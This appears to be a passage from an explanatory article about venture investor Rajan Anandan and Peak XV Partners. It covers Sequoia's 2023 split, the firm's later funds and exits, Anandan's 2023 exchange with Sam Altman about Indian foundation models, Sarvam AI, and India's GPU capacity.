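On 6 June 2023, Sequoia announced that it would split into three independent firms. The American and European business kept the name, the Chinese one became HongShan, and the Indian and Southeast Asian one became Peak XV Partners, after an early surveyors' name for Mount Everest. The three firms managed $53 billion, $56 billion and $9 billion respectively, according to the New York Times report *Venture Capital Giant Sequoia Spins Off China and India Units* (Hirsch, 2023).

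*Sequoia shifts to independent partnerships, separate brands* (Burroughs, 2023) quoted a note in which the three leaders gave their investors practical reasons for the split. They said the regional businesses had grown apart, and sharing a back office had become "more of a hindrance than an advantage". The common name confused people, and companies backed by one arm increasingly competed with companies backed by another.

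Hirsch described the decision in the context of tension between the United States and China. The US government was then drafting limits on American investment in Chinese technology, and the head of Sequoia's Chinese arm sat on the board of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

That pressure explains why Sequoia would want to separate from its Chinese business, but the Indian one had to leave too because of competition between portfolios. Business Today's *Brand confusion, portfolio conflicts, complexity in compliance* (2023) gives two examples, both involving India. An American company complained that an Indian rival was telling customers it was Sequoia's big bet in their field. Another objected to an investment the Indian team had made a year earlier, because it expected to compete with the startup one day. Sequoia India eventually sold its shares in the startup, and the American company never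 launched the rival product.

Little changed for startups at first. The regional arms had always made their own investment decisions, and the same people kept managing the same funds. In *Launching Peak XV Partners* (2023), Singh told founders that they could still say Sequoia Capital India had backed them. Surge continued under its own name. Peak XV had $2.5 billion left to invest and 11 managing directors, up from seven when Anandan was hired.

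The change was larger for the firms' owners and investors. The three firms were to stop sharing profits by the end of 2023, according to Fortune's *Making sense of Sequoia Capital breakup with China* (2023), and partners would no longer invest in each other's funds. The firms also became free to enter each other's territory. HongShan opened an office in Singapore, where Peak XV has its Southeast Asian team. Forbes' *Sequoia Spinoff Peak XV Returns To The Bay Area With New Partner* (2025) reported that Peak XV had set up a team in San Francisco and hired Arnav Sahu from the American startup program Y Combinator as its first partner there. Singh said the firm had no plans to invest billions in the United States but wanted to be near founders who were moving there to build their companies.

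### Peak XV's funds, share sales and departures

In its first large financial decision after the split, Peak XV gave back $465 million, or 16%, of the $2.85 billion it had raised in 2022. Indian share prices had risen so far by October 2024, when it made the cut, that the firm was struggling to find established companies at reasonable prices, according to Deccan Herald's *Peak XV cuts latest fund by $465 million*. Inc42's *Peak XV Pares Size Of Its Largest Fund By 16%, Slashes Fees* reported that the firm also lowered its yearly management fee from 2.5% to 2%, and its share of the profit on growth investments, meaning those in more mature companies, from 30% to 20%.

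In February 2026 Peak XV raised $1.3 billion for three new funds, its first as an independent firm. Two are for seed and venture investments in India, and one is for the wider Asia-Pacific region. Indian Startup News' *Peak XV raises $1.3 billion across three funds* (2026) put the firm's seed cheques at up to about $5 million and most of its venture cheques at $5 million to $15 million. The total is less than half of what the firm raised in 2022, but the two are not directly comparable because Peak XV still had money in its growth fund and did not need to raise more for it.

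By then Peak XV managed more than $10 billion and had invested in over 450 companies, more than 35 of which had gone public, according to DealStreetAsia's *Peak XV secures $1.3b in fresh capital to boost India, APAC investments*.

Those listings have let Peak XV sell shares on a large scale. The biggest success is the Indian investment app Groww. The firm was still selling its Groww stake in September 2026, an exit that VCCircle's *Peak XV moves forward with its $2 bn exit path* (2026) valued at $2 billion. A partner at another venture capital firm told Inc42 that it was the most successful exit by any venture fund in India, and credited Ashish Agrawal, another Peak XV managing director.

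Other sales went less well. VCCircle's *Peak XV Partners tastes a lemon in exit move from BFSI bet* (2026) reported a poor result in June, apparently on the insurer Go Digit. In October, Peak XV sold most of its remaining shares in the office-space company Awfis for a mediocre return, according to VCCircle's *Peak XV’s last leg out of a listed bet fetches sub-par returns* (2026).

Agrawal left in February 2026, soon after the Groww listing. Peak XV described his departure as a mutual decision. Two more managing directors, Ishaan Mittal and Tejeshwi Sharma, chose to follow him, and the three began raising their own fund. Outlook Business' *Senior-Level Churn Continues at Peak XV as Three MDs Exit VC Firm* reported that the firm promoted Abhishek Mohan to general partner and Saipriya Sarangan to chief operating officer. Several other senior partners had left since 2023.

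Anandan stayed, and Cobrapost's *Affordablity Is Key To AI Success In India* (2026) still described him as a managing director on 13 November 2026. The deals most clearly connected with him were made through Surge. More than half of the 23 startups in its eleventh group, which he introduced in September 2025, were AI companies. The rest included a sportswear brand co-founded by the cricketer Sachin Tendulkar. Other partners are generally responsible for Peak XV's larger investments. When the firm led a $75 million round in the rocket maker Astrobase on 30 November 2026, Ravishankar spoke for the firm, according to VCCircle's *Peak XV leads spacetech startup Astrobase's $75 mn funding round* (2026).

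Anandan's outside posts have been less prominent since he left Google and stopped chairing the internet industry association. The website of the Geoeconomic Hub, an Indian policy forum, has a profile of him that lists no dates or duties.

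## His public case on Indian AI, 2023 to 2026

Anandan's best-known public statement on AI is a question he asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in New Delhi on 7 June 2023, the day after Anandan's firm announced its new name. He asked where a small Indian team could build something substantial in foundation models, the large AI models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT, which was then six months old, runs on a foundation model.

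The question was mostly about money. A foundation model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training corrects them repeatedly until the model predicts its data well. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so developers use GPUs, chips first designed for computer graphics that carry out many simple calculations at once. They also need GPUs to run the finished model for users. A company that wants its own large model must therefore buy or rent hundreds or thousands of GPUs.

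### The exchange with Sam Altman

The Economic Times, an Indian business newspaper, hosted the event. Analytics Drift's *Sam Altman Says His Remarks About Possibility of Indian Model Like ChatGPT* has the fullest version of what Anandan asked. He first asked whether Altman saw openings for an Indian startup to build foundation models. Then he narrowed the question to a team of "three super-smart engineers" with "not 100, but USD 10 million each", and asked where it could build "something truly substantial".

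Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" and that Indian founders shouldn't try, but also that "it's your job to like try anyway". He said he believed both, according to Dixit's (2023) *Sam Altman says 'hopeless' for India to train ChatGPT-like AI*.

Anandan posted a clip of the exchange on Twitter and thanked Altman for the clear answer. He cited 5,000 years of Indian entrepreneurship and wrote that "we should never underestimate the Indian entrepreneur", adding, "We do intend to try." The clip spread further when CP Gurnani, head of the Indian technology services company Tech Mahindra, shared it with the words "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED".

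That Saturday, Altman told Gurnani that people had taken the remark out of context. "The question was about competing with us with $10 million," he wrote, and he still thought that would not work. He said this was the wrong question and the right one was what a startup could do that nobody had done before. He had no doubt that Indian startups would do that. Gurnani replied, "Point taken."

Altman's complaint about the budget was fair. Pradhan (2023), in *OpenAI CEO 'hopeless' comment to India, Tech Mahindra CEO responds*, left the three engineers and the money out of the question. The omission makes Anandan seem to ask whether India can build a ChatGPT, and Altman seem to judge a whole country, when he was judging what three people could do with $10 million, or perhaps $30 million if "each" meant each engineer. Phartiyal (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research*,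 reported that Altman also said at the event that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea". He was thinking of research that would improve public services such as health care, but the remark suggests he did not think Indians should leave AI alone.

Still, the missing budget doesn't explain everything. Anandan had asked where his imaginary team could do something worthwhile, which is close to the question Altman later said he should have asked. Altman instead answered the harder question of whether the team could beat OpenAI. On Anandan's question, his later tweet said only that the builders would have to find the answer themselves.

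### What $10 million buys

A later Indian project gives an idea of the cost. In 2025 the Indian government chose Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup, to build a national language model. According to the Wadhwani Foundation's *India's pragmatic path to large language models (LLMs)*, Sarvam was to build a new model with 70 billion parameters, and would have the use of 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips for half a year to do it.

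If those chips ran day and night for the whole period, they would supply about 18 million GPU-hours. At Rs 65 an hour, which the consultancy BCG gives as the price of GPU access in India in 2025, those hours would cost roughly Rs 116 crore, or about $13 million. At an assumed $2 an hour, they would cost $36 million. Neither figure includes salaries, data or failed experiments, and a 70-billion-parameter model was well short of the largest in the world. So Altman was right on the narrow point that a team with $10 million could not match OpenAI, though it could train a smaller model or adapt someone else's.

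Altman softened his position when he returned to Delhi on 5 February 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported results comparable to Western models' at a fraction of the cost. Speaking with India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, he said his earlier comment belonged to "a very specific time". He still thought it was expensive to stay among the most capable models, but said developers had made great progress with distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Storyboard18 quoted him as saying that small reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were "still expensive" to train, "but it's doable". Outlook Business' *Sam Altman In India* reported that he also expected the cost of AI to fall tenfold in a year, and that India was already OpenAI's second-largest market.

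A year later, in an interview in New Delhi that Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026) summarises, Altman praised India's narrower, specialised models. He said that an Indian company with enough funding could build at the frontier, but that frontier models had only become more expensive. His view of the $10 million team had therefore hardly changed since 2023, though he had become more encouraging about smaller models and richer Indian companies.

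### Peak XV's stake in Sarvam AI

By then Anandan's firm, Peak XV, had a financial interest in the answer because it had co-led Sarvam's seed round. It announced the investment on 7 December 2023 in *Sarvam's Mission to Build a UPI for AI* (2023). The announcement refers to "the last few months that we have been partners", so the firm probably invested after the exchange with Altman. There is no sign that Anandan was promoting a company his firm had already invested in when he asked his question.

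Peak XV was among the existing investors that took part when Sarvam raised $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion in June 2026, according to Prokerala's *Sarvam AI turns unicorn after raising $234 million in Series B round* (2026). The size of Peak XV's stake is unclear. In 2023 the firm also named Gan.ai, another Indian AI company, as part of its portfolio.

Anandan therefore has a reason to want Indians, and the Indian government, to believe in Indian models. He may still be right, and his firm presumably believes in them, since it has put its investors' money behind them. But his forecasts for the sector are also forecasts for the shares his firm owns, so they deserve the same skepticism as any owner's. However, many AI startups build products on models that other companies have trained, and they benefit from cheap models wherever those come from. A venture capital firm that invests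 in both kinds of company can do well even if the best model is American.

### Small models at low prices

The 2023 announcement sets out an argument that Anandan has since adopted. Its title refers to UPI, India's instant payment system, which by then handled 11 billion transactions a month. Sarvam's founders, Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar, wanted to deliver "$10 worth of AI value to 500 million Indians by 2030". That is $5 billion in total but only $10 per person, so the service has to be extremely cheap to run.

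Language affects that cost because a language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens, and the computing needed grows with the number of tokens. The tokenizer, which splits the text, learns common letter combinations from a body of text. If that text was mostly English, the tokenizer keeps many English words whole but breaks Hindi or Tamil words into fragments. If a sentence took 20 tokens in English and 60 in Hindi, to use invented numbers, the Hindi version would cost about three times as much to process. Peak XV wrote that Indian languages made up less than 1% of the training data of leading models, and that a tokenizer trained on them could make AI much cheaper to serve. In the same post, the firm imagined people making payments by voice, which would help those who can't easily read or type.

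The post gives the firm's view. Anandan's own statements from the following years are harder to establish, since much of the record is other people's summaries. In *India's AI Evolution*, an undated podcast from SparX by Mukesh Bansal that came after the firm's renaming, he discussed applications. He thought startups should offer large improvements on existing products, and that exploiting gaps in current AI models was unsustainable. For instance, a company that sells a tool for summarising long documents loses its business when the next general model can read them.

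Anirban Chowdhury, host of the podcast Corner Office Conversation, summarised Anandan's thesis as "localized, hyper-affordable AI models—not trillion-parameter ones". In the same episode, Anandan predicted 50 Indian AI unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) by 2030, and argued for computing capacity under Indian control, through investment in firms like Sarvam. The episode probably dates from 2026, because it covers the recent senior departures from Peak XV.

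This is better described as a change of emphasis from "We do intend to try" than as a retreat. The tweet sounded like a promise to take on OpenAI, but the question before it was about a team with $10 million, too little to train a trillion-parameter model. None of these statements is a call for India to match the largest American models. In 2023 Anandan stressed that Indians could build foundation models, and by 2026 he stressed what the models should cost and whom they should serve. His firm had already argued for low prices within six months of the Altman exchange.

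He has also said that India has too few AI researchers. Outlook Business' *India Needs 10,000–15,000 Top Tier AI Researchers to Win the Race* reported his estimate that the country has about 200 top AI researchers, compared with 3,000 in the United States and 2,300 in Britain. The target in the headline is his, and it is two to three times the American and British totals combined. It makes little sense as a minimum, since by his own figures the United States leads with 3,000. The shortage itself is more plausible, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) made a similar criticism of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI program, arguing that it had concentrated on chips and to some extent language models while neglecting data, talent and research. Anandan suggested the comparatively modest remedy of giving serious researchers access to 2,000 GPUs.

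### The November 2026 interview and the GPU count

Anandan made his boldest claim in mid-November 2026, when he told Rahul Kanwal, the head of the Indian broadcaster NDTV, in an interview that AI in India would be "won by Indian firms". According to Cobrapost, he pointed to growing investment in the sector and said that India had started late but catches up remarkably fast. As evidence, he said that India had "less than 10,000 active GPUs" at the end of 2025 and that the number had risen tenfold "over the last 8-9 months". That would put the total below 100,000.

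His starting figure is much lower than the official ones. In March 2025 PIB, the Indian government's press office, announced that the IndiaAI Mission had made 10,000 GPUs available, out of 18,693 planned for a shared national facility. BCG put the number at 34,000 in 2025. Digital Watch's *Driving Indias AI Future Growth Innovation and Impact* summarises a conference session at which the minister Jayant Chaudhary gave a figure of 38,000 and said the government was aiming for 100,000.

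The word "active" may account for the difference. A government can count a GPU once a supplier has agreed to provide it, even if the chip is still on order, uninstalled or without a customer. Anandan was apparently counting only chips in use. If his figure and BCG's are both right, fewer than three in ten of the GPUs announced by the end of 2025 were in use. The real share would be even lower, because his figure covers the whole country, including chips that private companies bought for themselves, while the official program covers only the shared facility. He may also have excluded older or weaker GPUs. He did not define "active" in the remarks that Cobrapost relayed.

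The tenfold rise is harder to check. Some large installations make rapid growth plausible. According to NVIDIA, the Indian cloud company Yotta has a system with more than 20,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which alone would be twice Anandan's figure for all of India at the end of 2025. But 100,000 is also the government's target, and the official counts don't show how many chips were running in the autumn of 2026. Part of the increase could be machines that India acquired in 2025 and switched on later. His figures are best treated as an informed investor's estimate, and their low starting point makes the growth look larger than it would in the official series.

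### Objections to building Indian models

One objection to Anandan's view is that India may not need its own large models. The Wadhwani Foundation argued that public money does more good strengthening local capacity, for example in speech technology for Indian languages, than replicating global foundation models. In Hindustan Times' *Become creators, not just consumers of tech* (2026), the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa argued similarly and expected future growth to come from smaller, specialised models. The chip engineer Vinod Dham answered that India would have to master foundation models before it could make later breakthroughs.

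Anandan prefers cheap local models, which puts him closer to Wadhwa on size and closer to Dham on who should build them. Sarvam has taken a similar approach. It chose smaller models at first because gathering and processing more data would have raised its prices, according to Outlook Business' *Changemakers 2024*. At the India AI Summit in February 2026, it launched a 105-billion-parameter model, which is large for an Indian company but about a tenth of the size Anandan thinks unnecessary.

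Money is a more serious difficulty. Critics doubt that Indian venture funds will pay for models that cost tens of millions of dollars to train and may be out of date within a year. Sarvam's history partly supports their view. Venture capital firms funded its start, with Lightspeed leading a $41 million round in 2023. But HCLTech, an Indian technology services company, put up $150 million of the $234 million that Sarvam raised in June 2026, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). HCLTech also wants to sell Sarvam's models to its clients. The government supplied Sarvam with chips.

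Indian-language AI startups raised $399 million in 2026 up to late October, according to *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Das, 2026). Sarvam received $345 million of this, and the other startups shared $54 million. These figures exclude data centres and most AI applications, so they do not refute Anandan's remark about money flowing into the sector. They do show that investors' confidence in Indian-language models was concentrated in one company.

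Kumar replies that the models need less money than people assume. He told Padmanabhan (2026), in *Sarvam AI can train competitive models*, that Sarvam has shown a company can develop advanced models with far fewer resources. Subsidised chips are part of the reason. About 44% of the IndiaAI Mission's Rs 10,372 crore, or some Rs 4,500 crore, goes towards cheaper computing for startups and universities, according to the science magazine Shaastra.

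Sarvam also faces global competitors. In *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, Dhruvaraj (2026) described a market already crowded with them, in which Sarvam was betting on local languages and on running its models inside India. Anandan's own warning to startups applies here. If global models are weak in Tamil or Marathi, that is a gap in current models that OpenAI or Google may close. Sarvam would then have to win customers on price, or because they want to keep their data with an Indian supplier. Anandan was running Google's business in India when the competition regulator found that it had abused its dominance in search, so he knows better than most how well a foreign company can do there.

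Raghavan made the case for independence at the Bengaluru Tech Summit, a few days after Anandan's interview. Under colonial rule India exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth. Now, he said, it exports data and imports intelligence, and it must avoid becoming a digital colony (Business Today, *India's ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success*, 2026). The comparison is loose, because a country that exports data still has the data, and Indians who use ChatGPT get something useful from it. But it fits for profits, which flow abroad, and for control, because a company that rents foreign AI depends on its supplier's prices and on the supplier's government.

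An Indian model removes only part of that dependence. The government assigned Nvidia chips to Sarvam, and Yotta's chips are also Nvidia's. *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Nvidia also became a shareholder in Sarvam in August 2026, as part of a $75 million investment round. The Indian-controlled computing capacity that Anandan calls for would put the machines in Indian data centres, but an American company would still design their chips.
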